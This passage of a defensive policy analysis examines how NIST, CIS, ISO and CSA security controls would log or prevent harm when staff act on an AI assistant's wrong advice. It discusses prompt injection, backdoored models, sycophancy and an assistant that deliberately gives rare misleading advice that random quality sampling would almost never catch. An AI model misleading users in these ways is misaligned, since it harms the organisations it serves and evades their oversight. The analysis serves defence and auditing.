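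The reply works less well when the errors are rare and follow a pattern. The same company gets about two million answers in a month of 20 working days. Suppose its quality team grades 200 of them at random each month. If 1% of answers are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, so the team will soon notice ordinary inaccuracy. If the assistant gives deliberately misleading advice once in 100,000 answers, or 20 times a month, the sample has about a 0.2% chance of containing an example. The team would take around 42 years, on average, to grade one.

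The team could do better by concentrating on risky subjects. If all 20 misleading answers concern permissions, and permissions account for 20,000 of the month's answers, a sample of 200 of those 20,000 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one misleading answer. That is a large improvement for the same work. A reviewer still has to recognise the answer as misleading, though, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that people can become worse at this as models become more persuasive.

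Many companies judge an assistant by user satisfaction, and an assistant that tells people what they want to hear will probably score well. If the supplier uses those ratings for further training, the next version may be even more agreeable. A quality team that relied on satisfaction scores would then report improvement while the advice got worse.

When a harmful permission change is discovered, nobody yet knows whether an outdated page, a planted instruction or the model itself caused it. If a quality team assumes an honest error, it will correct the page and close the case, and the conversation may be gone by the time a second incident makes the first look suspicious. Where advice affects access, money or code, it is therefore safer to preserve the conversation and the material the assistant read before deciding which team should handle the problem.

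## What do NIST's security controls require?

Anyone investigating a harmful permission change has to rely on the records the organisation kept. In US federal agencies, those records follow NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a control catalogue of nearly 500 pages known as SP 800-53. Federal information systems must use it, including those a contractor runs for an agency. Private companies can choose to adopt it.

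NIST's catalogue lists human errors, natural disasters and structural failures, as well as attacks, among the threats it addresses. An administrator who follows an assistant's bad advice and opens the entire file store to a backup account has made a human error, so the incident is within the catalogue's scope even without an attack. But most of the relevant controls could work as intended in this case and still keep no record of the advice.

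### How the catalogue works

NIST groups the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AU-3, for example, is a control in the Audit and Accountability (AU) family. A base control states what the organisation must do, and a discussion beneath it explains the control and gives examples. Control enhancements add to the base control and are numbered in brackets, so AU-3(1) extends AU-3.

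Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires organisations to retain audit records but lets them choose for how long. One organisation could keep its records for 30 days and another for seven years, and both could comply.

A baseline is a predefined set of controls. The organisation rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. It then takes the matching baseline from a companion document, SP 800-53B, and adapts it to its own risks. An overlay provides much of this adaptation in advance for one technology or type of use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and specify values that the controls leave open.

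FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current wording of the audit controls, from version 5.2.0 of the catalogue. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, assigns controls to its own classes, B, C and D, and fills in some of their blanks itself.

### What the audit controls record

AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event its systems will log. NIST defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a system" and gives examples such as password changes, failed logins and the use of administrative privileges. The administrator's permission change would almost certainly count as an event. The assistant's answer is also an observable occurrence, so an organisation could choose to log it, but AU-2 does not require it to.

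Two parts of AU-2 could support logging the assistant's answer. The organisation must explain why the events it logs are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards, which would be hard to do if it left out the answers while knowing that staff were changing permissions on the assistant's advice. The discussion also suggests considering related events, such as the steps of a process spread across several systems, and the answer and the permission change could count as two such steps. An auditor could raise either point, but the organisation still decides which events to log.

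AU-3 specifies what each audit record must establish. The invented entries below show what a compliant record of the permission change might contain.

| What AU-3 requires | Entry for the permission change |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Access right changed |
| When it occurred | 3 June, 14:32 |
| Where it occurred | Access-management server |
| Source of the event | The administrator's account |
| Outcome | Success: the backup account can read every folder |
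| Identities associated with it | The administrator, the backup account and the file store |

NIST's discussion explains "source" in terms of user or process identifiers, meaning whoever or whatever triggered the event in the system, so the term probably doesn't cover the assistant, even though the idea came from it. The last row is broader, because it covers any "entities associated with the event". An organisation could interpret that to include the assistant, but the access-management software cannot detect that the administrator consulted one.

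AU-12 requires systems to generate records for the types of event that the organisation chose under AU-2, with the content that AU-3 specifies. FedRAMP applies AU-12 to every component where audit capability is available, which could include an assistant that is part of a cloud service. The assistant would still log only those types of event.

The enhancement AU-12(1) requires organisations to combine records from different components into one audit trail with reliably aligned times. This would place the assistant's answer and the permission change on the same timeline, if the organisation logged both. It would not show that the answer led to the change, because matching events by time is unreliable when an administrator is busy. FedRAMP requires this enhancement only in Class D.

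AU-14, Session Audit, comes closest to capturing the conversation itself. It requires the ability to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session in circumstances the organisation defines. NIST expects organisations to use it in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person, and to consult lawyers and privacy officials. An administrator with a failing backup would give nobody a reason to turn on recording beforehand. None of FedRAMP's classes include AU-14.

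If a supplier hosts the assistant, the conversation may be stored on the supplier's systems. AU-16 covers coordinating audit information between organisations. NIST notes that in such arrangements, the first system often records only who made a request, while later systems record that it came from an authorised person. A company would therefore need to ask its supplier specifically for the text of the answers and find out how long the supplier keeps them.

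### Proving who did what

AU-10, Non-repudiation, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions. A digital signature on a contract is an example of such evidence. FedRAMP requires AU-10 only in Class D, where the actions must include modifying, approving, sending and receiving data.

AU-10 would strengthen the evidence that the administrator made the permission change, so the administrator could no longer claim that someone else had made it. This is useful when an attacker may have stolen an account. If the administrator made the change on an assistant's advice, the evidence is accurate but omits that advice, and its strength could discourage investigators from looking further.

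The same control could also let an organisation keep proof that the assistant's recommendation reached the administrator, because NIST's discussion includes "receiving specific information" among the actions that non-repudiation can establish. AU-10(1) goes further by tying the producer's identity to the information. If an organisation treated the assistant as the producer, the recommendation would carry a verifiable label identifying the assistant as its source.

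Such a label might have helped West Midlands Police trace the fictitious football match back to Copilot. But it would have had to stay attached to the claim each time someone retyped or summarised it, and ordinary office software does not guarantee that. FedRAMP does not include AU-10(1) in any class.

### Access, monitoring and training

AC-6, Least Privilege, is the control most likely to reveal that the advice was bad. It applies to processes as well as people, so a backup account with access to the entire file store breaches it if a narrower permission would work, whoever suggested the change. AC-6(7) requires the organisation to review users' privileges periodically and remove those that are no longer justified. An equivalent review of service accounts could find the excess access. AC-6(9) requires a log of privileged functions, which would include the administrator's change.

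Neither enhancement would show why the administrator granted so much access. AC-6 also does little to prevent the change, because administrators' jobs require the power to grant access. Plenty of harmful advice, such as a recommendation to postpone a security patch, involves no excess privilege.

SI-4, part of the System and Information Integrity family, requires organisations to monitor their systems for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. The administrator used an authorised account for an authorised function, so the change itself might raise no alarm. Monitoring could detect the consequences, such as someone using the backup account to copy large numbers of files. SI-4(20) adds monitoring of privileged users, but this would cover the administrator's actions, not the quality of the advice the administrator received.

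PM-12 requires an insider-threat programme with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. FedRAMP's *Program Management (PM)* gives the control's current text, a single sentence that does not say who or what counts as an insider. NIST's narrower discussion in the 2020 edition describes detecting "malicious insider activity" and monitoring employees. It emphasises personnel records because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. An administrator who trusted an AI assistant's wrong answer would show none of these signs. The incident team could still be useful afterwards if one of its members thought to ask what the assistant had recommended.

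AT-2 requires security training for all users, including managers and contractors. The training must include lessons from internal and external security incidents, which already gives organisations a reason to cover AI advice. One enhancement covers social engineering, and NIST's definition of that includes tricking someone into an action that harms a system. The definition fits an attacker who plants instructions to make an assistant mislead an employee, but it fits less well when an outdated wiki page misleads them, because nobody is trying to trick anyone.

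Another enhancement, AT-2(4), covers training staff to recognise suspicious messages and anomalous system behaviour. NIST's examples of warning signs in emails include poor grammar and unfamiliar senders. But a bad answer from an approved assistant will usually be well written and come from a tool the employee uses every day. The records that AT-4 requires would show that the administrator had attended the course, but not whether they checked this answer. The trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that training may also have limited effects.

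### The overlays for AI systems

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 for AI through overlays rather than write a separate catalogue. In its presentation *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST says the controls for managing cybersecurity risks to AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software. NIST says organisations will not have to use the overlays.

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the project on 14 August 2025. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the paper describes risks distinctive to AI, "particularly around model integrity, training data security, and potential misuse". An approved assistant can give an employee a wrong answer even when none of these risks is involved.

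The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or classifies things;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Approved tools could fall under the first, third or fourth. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's examples include an "enterprise copilot" agent that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. An employee who uses such a tool probably won't distinguish between its advice and its actions, but an organisation might need two overlays to cover both.

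NIST (2026) published an annotated outline in January for discussion at a workshop. It proposes a series of reports numbered IR 8605. The first gives the overview and method, and four volumes follow: A for predictive AI, B for generative AI, C for developers, and D for single and multiple agents. NIST plans to release them in that order.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) to comply with the September executive order on terminology. The five use cases did not change. In early December, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline and listed no draft of any IR 8605 report.

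| Planned step | Target date | On the project page in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First overlay draft for public comment | Early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025 | Only the January outline |
| Drafts of IR 8605 and volume A | By the end of June 2026 | Not listed |
| Drafts of volumes B, C and D | During 2026 and 2027 | Not listed |
| Final versions of all volumes | 2027, if resources allow | Not yet due |

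The first drafts are therefore at least five months behind the January schedule, which replaced an earlier target. A company that wants controls for its assistants now will have to adapt the catalogue on its own.

### How the overlays choose their controls

In the outline, NIST maps the attacks in its adversarial machine learning taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and then tailors the selected controls to the use case. Each sample control includes a line for the relevant attack.

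The taxonomy starts from attacks, which makes it easy to overlook harm that involves no attacker. It has no entry for mistakes an assistant makes without being attacked, so NIST has nothing there to map to a control. The draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, keeps the same structure.

The sample controls also address some problems other than attacks. The guidance for CM-4, on analysing the impact of changes, warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or make a model less accurate. The guidance for SA-15(1) says that organisations shouldn't deploy models that miss their quality targets. Both could reduce the amount of bad advice but wouldn't record it.

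The sample guidance for SI-4(2) is more typical. It calls for monitoring all activity associated with a deployed model, which could include an assistant's answers, but the monitoring is meant to detect attempts to subvert the model or extract information about it. A monitor built for those purposes could store the backup recommendation without flagging it.

The outline's list of controls is incomplete and covers only predictive AI. It includes AU-2 but not AU-3, AU-10, AU-12, AT-2 or PM-12, so the outline proposes no AI-specific changes to those five. NIST may still consider them necessary, since it assumes that organisations already have the moderate baseline, which includes AU-3, AU-12 and AT-2. NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps and suggest new controls, so a later volume could still address advice.

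### Can a sound system give advice that counts as a security failure?

According to the project page, the overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users". In security, confidentiality means only authorised people can see information, integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means people can use it when they need it.

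Suppose the administrator's assistant has leaked nothing, nobody has tampered with it, and it answers promptly. It reads a genuine but outdated wiki page and recommends opening the file store. As soon as the administrator follows this advice, the file store loses confidentiality, even though the assistant's own confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. An overlay would cover this failure if it also protected the systems that the assistant's users control, but not if it protected only the AI system.

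The second interpretation is reasonable because SP 800-53 already covers human error, and the project's reference to "users" suggests that NIST is interested in more than the model. Still, the outline's sample controls mostly protect models, their data and the systems that run them. If NIST intends the broader interpretation, it could make that clear in the volumes on generative AI and agents.

Other bad advice falls outside even the broader interpretation. If a well-functioning assistant recommends a poor cloud supplier and the finance chief signs the contract, the company may lose millions without any information being disclosed, altered or made unavailable. The fictitious match in the West Midlands Police report is a subtler case. The report was false, but integrity in security concerns improper changes, so storing a false statement unaltered does not violate it.

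Leaving such cases to other teams is reasonable, as it is for most ordinary errors. It is much harder to justify for advice about permissions, code or security settings, because a wrong answer there can cause the losses the catalogue is meant to prevent.

### NIST's other work on AI

The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve, whereas SP 800-53 lists specific controls. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft's three focus areas. The first, Secure, covers the cybersecurity challenges of integrating AI into an organisation, including its use in power grids and customer service. The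 other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An AI assistant that advises security analysts could fall under both Secure and the defence area.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software and AI agents. The overlay outline's guidance for AC-6 applies least privilege to "non-human identities" and suggests giving services their own identities instead of shared ones. When an agent with its own identity changes a permission, the log records the change under that agent's name.

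This would not help directly when an employee makes the change, but it could help indirectly. Before an organisation can label a recommendation with the assistant that produced it, as AU-10(1) allows, it needs a reliable identity for that assistant.

NIST's clearest treatment of overreliance is in its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists 12 risks, one of which, "Human-AI Configuration", includes automation bias and overreliance. It adds that excessive deference can make other problems worse, such as confabulation, its term for hallucination. None of the SP 800-53 controls discussed above comes as close to describing an employee who accepts a confidently stated wrong answer.

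However, the profile and the catalogue are not well connected. NIST says organisations can use the AI Risk Management Framework alongside its security framework. But the overlay project's page does not list the Generative AI Profile among the three NIST publications on AI that the overlays will draw on. An organisation could therefore recognise overreliance in its AI risk assessment, yet keep audit records that cannot be used to investigate it.

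### The smallest change that would record AI advice

Adding a seventh required element to AU-3 would affect every system that uses the control, including many whose users never consult an AI tool. A smaller change would be to use AU-3(1), which requires audit records to contain additional information that the organisation specifies. CSF Tools' *AU-3(1): Additional Audit Information* lists this enhancement in the moderate and high baselines. FedRAMP requires it in Classes C and D but has not specified the additional information.

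An overlay could therefore record AI advice without any change to the catalogue. The wording below is an illustration and does not come from NIST:

> For changes to access rights, payments and live code, the identifier of any AI recommendation the user consulted about the change, or "none declared".

The overlay would also need to add one event type under AU-2 for recommendations on any of these subjects, or the identifier would have no logged event to refer to.

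In the backup example, the assistant would attach an identifier to its answer and store the answer under it. When the administrator changed the permission, the access-management software would prompt for the identifier, or fill it in automatically if the administrator had followed a link from the answer. The audit record would then contain the identifier as well as the same six elements as before, so an investigator could find the advice. The organisation would need to keep the stored answer and the audit record for the same length of time, which it could arrange through the retention period that AU-11 lets it set.

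The change would have drawbacks. NIST cautions that software may limit what information can be added, and older systems may have no suitable field. It also warns that extra information can mislead. An identifier would show that the administrator had consulted the assistant, but not whether the advice had changed the decision. Administrators might also choose "none declared" out of haste or embarrassment, so the organisation would need to check a sample of those entries against the assistant's own records.

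The field would also depend on people passing on the identifier with the advice. At Meta, the employee who made the change had read the agent's answer on a forum and may never have used the agent directly. The access-management record could have identified the agent only if the forum post had displayed the identifier and the employee had copied it.

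## What do the CIS Controls and ISO standards require?

A private company that finds NIST's catalogue too long can use the CIS Controls, a shorter, prioritised list of defences from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS). Thousands of enterprises use them, according to CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026). Other companies seek certification to a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes its computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission as ISO/IEC. Both CIS and ISO expect organisations to keep logs and train staff. In the backup example, a company could do both and still have nothing that connects the assistant's answer to the permission change.

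### How the CIS Controls work

Version 8.1 of the CIS Controls has 18 controls. Each covers a broad subject, such as audit logs or staff training, and consists of specific tasks called safeguards. CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups so that a small firm can start with the essentials. IONIX's *CIS Control 8 Explained* notes that the groups are cumulative, so a company in group 3 also does everything in groups 1 and 2. For example, the safeguard on collecting audit logs applies to all three groups, but the one on detailed logs applies only to groups 2 and 3. A small firm could therefore follow CIS's advice for its group and still keep a much less detailed record of a permission change than a bank would.

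CIS says the logs kept under Control 8, Audit Log Management, should help a company "detect, understand, or recover from an attack", and notes that they are sometimes the only evidence that an attack succeeded. In Safeguard 8.5, CIS asks for detailed logs on any system that holds sensitive data. These should include the event source, date, username, timestamp, source and destination addresses, and "other useful elements that could assist in a forensic investigation".

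The log of the administrator's change would therefore show who made it, when, and from which computer. The open-ended final phrase could also cover the identifier of an AI recommendation, if somebody at the company thought to log it. Safeguard 8.5 could apply to the assistant itself too, since conversations about permissions and suppliers are often sensitive. But a log with every element the safeguard names might show only that the administrator used the assistant at 14:20, without the text of the answer.

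### Training against human deception

Control 14 covers security awareness and skills training. CIS explains that attackers find it easier to entice a user to click a link or open an attachment than to break in through the network. Its policy template recommends topical reminders during the year, such as warnings about phishing in tax season and fake delivery emails during the holidays. These examples all involve one person trying to fool another, so, like NIST's examples of suspicious emails, they would not prepare employees for a wrong answer from an approved AI assistant.

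Control 14 covers accidents as well as deception. CIS mentions sending sensitive data to the wrong recipient and losing a portable device. Among the safeguards that usecure's *Mastering CIS Control 14* lists are recognising social engineering (14.2), handling data (14.4) and the causes of unintentional data exposure (14.5). The backup case fits 14.5 best, because the administrator exposed the files without meaning to. A trainer could use it as an example because the safeguard as written already covers it, but it would have to occur to the trainer that AI advice can be a cause.

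Safeguard 14.9 adds training for particular roles. Tripwire's *CIS Control 14* quotes three examples: secure administration courses for IT staff, OWASP Top 10 training for web developers, and advanced social-engineering training for people in high-profile roles. Administrators and finance chiefs, whose mistakes with AI advice could do the most damage, would already be taking these courses.

### The AI companion guides

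On 20 April 2026, CIS released three guides that apply version 8.1 of its Controls to AI systems. There is one each for language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. On 27 July, CIS (2026) added an interactive spreadsheet for tracking the work. The spreadsheet is organised around asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chains, and data protection.

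Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, co-wrote the guides. According to CIS (2026), Astrix contributed expertise in agents, MCP servers and "non-human identities", meaning the keys and service accounts that connect AI systems to company resources, while Cequence drew on its work securing applications and their interfaces. Both sell products in these areas, which may help explain why the guides' published descriptions focus on what AI systems can access and include little about what employees believe. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the companies' work gives them practical knowledge of where credentials leak.

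| Subject | What CIS describes | What it would do in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Mapping controls to AI assets, systems and workflows, with clear ownership | Show that the company has the assistant and who is responsible for it |
| Authorisation | Strict lists of permitted tools, and identity checks on every tool call | Limit the assistant's access, but not the administrator's |
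| Human approval | Mandatory for an agent's high-impact actions | Nothing, if the administrator makes the change by hand |
| Logging | Tracing of agents' actions, and auditable MCP interactions | Possibly show which wiki page the assistant read |
| Staff training | No specific measure in CIS's descriptions of the guides or workbook | Nothing beyond the existing Control 14 |

Of these measures, logging is the most useful to an investigator. If the assistant searched the wiki through MCP, a log of the search could help the investigator tell an outdated page from a planted instruction. Where the log is kept also matters, because whoever owns the system an agent runs on controls its logs and memory. For this reason, CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* distinguishes agents that run on the supplier's systems from those that run on the company's own.

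The same article contrasts the model layer, which is about "predicting text", with the agent layer, which is about "taking action". An employee who acts on an assistant's answer doesn't fit this division well, since the model only predicts text but the employee then takes action. The article also warns of agents placing "blind trust in another agent's output". It has no similar warning about people trusting an assistant's output, although the experiments on wrong advice suggest that people need one at least as much.

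CIS's descriptions of its AI guides don't mention any change to Control 14, which covers staff training, to address AI advice. CIS says the language-model guide translates the intent of each control, so it presumably discusses Control 14. But CIS lists asset management, secure configuration, identity, logging, vulnerability management and supplier governance as areas whose safeguards map directly to AI, and leaves out staff training. The special risks it names for language models include prompt injection, retrieval poisoning, tools with too many permissions and model updates imposed by the supplier, but not overreliance by employees. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) likewise describes its task as interpreting the existing safeguards for agents. Interpretive guides don't change the wording of the safeguards, so a company that has trained its staff only to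 spot phishing would probably still pass a review of safeguard 14.2.

### Adopting a catalogue and earning a certificate

Any organisation can choose to adopt the CIS Controls. Illinois State University, for example, requires each of its systems to comply with Control 8 at the level of the implementation group for the business unit that owns it. The university wrote that rule itself and can check its own compliance.

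ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that wants a certificate hires an independent certification body to examine its practice. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. For example, Snode, a South African cyber-defence firm that uses AI, earned its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after an assessment by the certification body SanCert, according to the company announcement *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (ITWeb, 2026).

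The certificate covers Snode's management system, which is how the firm sets policies, assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The auditor does not certify that every answer from the firm's AI is correct. A buyer who sees such a certificate can reasonably infer that the supplier has made someone responsible for handling errors, but not that errors are rare.

A company can earn a management-system certificate against ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, on AI, because both set requirements for management systems. ISO/IEC 27002 and 27090 give guidance and don't lead to such a certificate.

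### Logs and awareness in ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls. A company compares its own measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on implementing the controls.

ISO 27001's control A.6.3 requires security awareness, education and training suited to each person's job. ControlMap's *Awareness & Training*, a comparison of security frameworks, matches it to CIS safeguards 14.1 and 14.2 and to NIST's AT-2. Such comparisons let companies run one training programme instead of three, but a course that leaves out AI advice can then count towards all three frameworks.

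Control A.8.15 requires organisations to produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests logging the use of privileges, which would cover the administrator's change, and recording user identities, times, devices and network addresses. The assistant's answer could also count as a "relevant event", but the company decides what is relevant, much as it would under NIST's AU-2.

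An auditor's influence over how a company handles bad AI advice depends on the company's own risk assessment. If the company has identified such advice as a risk to its access controls, the auditor can ask how it addresses that risk and expect evidence. If the assessment omits the risk, a competent auditor might still raise it, but no control in the annex mentions it by name.

### Responsible use in ISO/IEC 42001

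ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it is specifically about AI. It covers organisations that use AI products as well as those that provide them, and the European edition of March 2026 keeps the same scope (ISO/IEC, 2026). A company that buys an AI assistant for its staff can therefore seek certification even if it develops no AI itself.

One control in the standard's own annex covers event logs. The organisation must decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep them, and must keep them at least while the system is in use. The accompanying guidance suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. This goes further than ISO/IEC 27001 because each use of the assistant counts as an event to log. But a recommendation to widen a backup account's permissions looks like a normal output for an IT assistant, so a log that recorded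 only unusual outputs would miss it.

Other controls require the organisation to have processes and objectives for responsible use and to use the system for its intended purpose. The guidance on objectives gives the example of human oversight, with reviewers who check outputs and have the authority to override them. A company could turn this into a specific rule, such as requiring administrators to confirm AI advice about access rights with a second source. Its auditor could then ask for proof that administrators follow the rule. The event-log control doesn't require the log to record reviewers' decisions, so the company would have to collect that evidence separately.

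More detailed guidance on oversight may follow. A Luxembourg government list of standards under development, from Portail Qualité, includes ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, and another on the quality of generative AI's output.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and attacks on AI

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026. It gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems, for organisations of any size that develop or use them. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each threat gets about a page on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and limit it.

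Of the five possible causes of the administrator's bad advice, the standard would help with planted text and a backdoored model. According to ISO27001security, it largely disregards accidents such as design flaws and bugs, as well as insider threats within the organisations that develop and use AI, and it addresses threats that concern an AI system's owner rather than its users. This is a consultancy's opinion, and parts of the commentary seem to date from 2023, but it fits the published scope. Like NIST's attack taxonomy, the standard does not obviously cover the other three causes, which are an outdated wiki page, an answer shaped to please the user and a deliberately misleading recommendation.

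### ISO/IEC 24970 and AI system logs

ISO/IEC 24970 is the most likely to fill the gap because it covers logging by AI systems. European standards bodies are adopting it in parallel to support the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act. CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which refers to ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to support the same duties.

ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI system logging, is probably still unpublished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached final draft, the last stage before publication. In mid-November, the project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, still listed the German version as a final draft, although the page's title refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" as if the standard had been published. In early December, a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*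 also still listed it as a final draft. The details below come from the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026, and the final text may differ.

The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and transmission of information to or from users.
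- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, a gradual change in a model's performance.
- **Human oversight:** interventions by people, and audits.

A wrong answer, such as the West Ham match that Copilot invented, could count as a software error, which the draft defines as an "erroneous result produced by the use of software product". But a trigger works only if something detects the error, and a fluent hallucination produces no error message. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, has the same limitation. The information it lists as required is mostly about errors that software can recognise, including error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

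The trigger for user requests is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. The draft lists communication between users and the AI system, and the system's use of stored or external data, as possible sources of log information. Under this standard, a company could therefore keep the administrator's question, the wiki text and the recommendation, which would be enough to start working out why the advice was bad.

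### How risk decides what to log

ISO/IEC designed the standard for use with a risk management system. The organisation has to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. It must explain and justify its criteria in its technical documentation.

Suppose a company's risk assessment for its assistant lists prompt injection and customer data leaks. The company logs suspicious inputs and answers that contain personal details, and documents its reasons. The log may not keep the backup recommendation, because it fits neither category. If the assessment also listed the risk of administrators acting on wrong advice about access, the same rules would justify keeping every answer about access.

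This makes sense as a way to limit logging, which the draft says can be costly and slow a system down. But the draft's introduction also says that developers and others cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An organisation that waits for its first incident to learn what to log may have no record of that incident.

### Does the log show what the human did?

Under the draft, a log entry can include five components. An annex gives an example information model, a data structure that organisations can adapt. The invented entries below use the five components to record the assistant's answer and a hypothetical refusal, in which the administrator rejects the advice inside the assistant.

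| Component | The assistant's answer | The administrator's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3 June, 14:20 | 3 June, 14:24 |
| Source identifier | The assistant's language model | The administrator |
| Event code | Inference event (the model produced an output) | User override event |
| Payload | The question, the wiki text and the recommendation | "Rejected: too much access" |
| Severity | Low | Medium |

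The draft therefore allows logs to include some human responses. It gives user overrides as an example several times, and a person can write the log entry for an override manually. A log can also include decisions made through a "human-in-the-loop" mechanism, such as approving a transaction. If an agent proposed the permission change and the administrator clicked "allow", the AI system's log could include that click.

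In the backup case, the administrator reads the assistant's answer, opens the access-management software and makes the change there at 14:32, without rejecting or clicking anything in the assistant. No trigger in the draft clearly applies to this. "User request outcome" most naturally means the result the AI system returned, and an intervention for human oversight seems to mean someone correcting the system rather than acting on its answer.

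The draft would still allow a company to record the change, because log entries can come from external systems. It also requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's intended purpose and technically feasible. A company could reasonably conclude that this requirement does or doesn't cover the permission change.

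Recording overrides but not acceptances would also be misleading. If an assistant made 1,000 recommendations about access in a month and users formally rejected 50, the other 950 would include advice that people followed, ignored or passed to a colleague. The log would contain the most detail about the 50 rejections, where bad advice was least likely to do harm.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a competing catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix, with 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year. It lists inference logs and output tests among the evidence for an audit, and asks developers to keep model versions traceable to their training data and to deployed systems. This traceability would help establish which version of a model gave bad advice.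 But the guidelines are for companies that develop models, so an employer might see the evidence only if its contract with the supplier provides for that. An inference log also normally ends with the model's output, so it would not show what the employee then decided.

### A change to one CIS safeguard and one ISO control

CIS could bring AI advice into its training requirements by adding an example to safeguard 14.9. The wording here is an illustration, not a CIS proposal:

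> For staff who can change access rights, payments or live code, practice in checking AI recommendations against an independent source.

The addition would fit the safeguard's structure, because administrators and developers already have role-specific courses. An instructor could give administrators an assistant that draws on an outdated wiki page and see who checks the page itself. It is uncertain how much this practice would improve decisions at work, but it would at least address the situation that administrators face.

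For ISO, the event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001 is a better place for a change than ISO/IEC 27001's general logging control, because it already applies whenever an AI system is in use. It could gain one sentence, again only as an illustration:

> Where people act on the system's recommendations about access rights, payments or live code, the organisation shall record each recommendation and whether the person followed, changed or rejected it.

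The assistant can't observe what happens in the access-management software, so the company would have to connect the two systems or ask the administrator. A certificate would give the company a reason to do this properly. An auditor could pick 25 recommendations about access at random and ask for the recorded response to each. If a tenth of all such recommendations had no recorded response, the auditor would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one of those. The company could still exclude the control, but it would have to justify the exclusion in its statement of applicability.

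## Which controls work before the employee acts?

A record of an AI tool's bad advice helps investigators only after an employee has acted on it, for example by changing a permission or sending money. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Lenny Zeltser recommends that organisations teach employees when to escalate, require confirmation for high-impact actions, close the gap in the audit trail, and include AI tools in security exercises. All of these except closing the audit gap can prevent or limit harm even if nobody logs the advice.

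### One permission change

Zeltser wants employees to contact the security team when a tool recommends something outside normal parameters or suggests bypassing a process. Suppose the assistant again recommends giving the backup account access to the entire file store, when the backup needs only one more folder. That may seem normal to an administrator whose backup keeps failing, so the company has to specify which actions require contacting security. The administrator can follow the rule "ask security before giving any service account access to a whole file store" without knowing whether the assistant is wrong.

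If the administrator doesn't ask, a second approver can still stop the change. The access-management software holds the request until another administrator approves it, much as companies require two people to approve a wire transfer. Zeltser would apply this to payments, permission changes and data exports that an AI tool recommends. But the software can't detect which requests began with AI advice, so requiring approval for every request of a given kind is simpler. That would also cover requests based on AI advice that an employee received second-hand, as happened at Meta.

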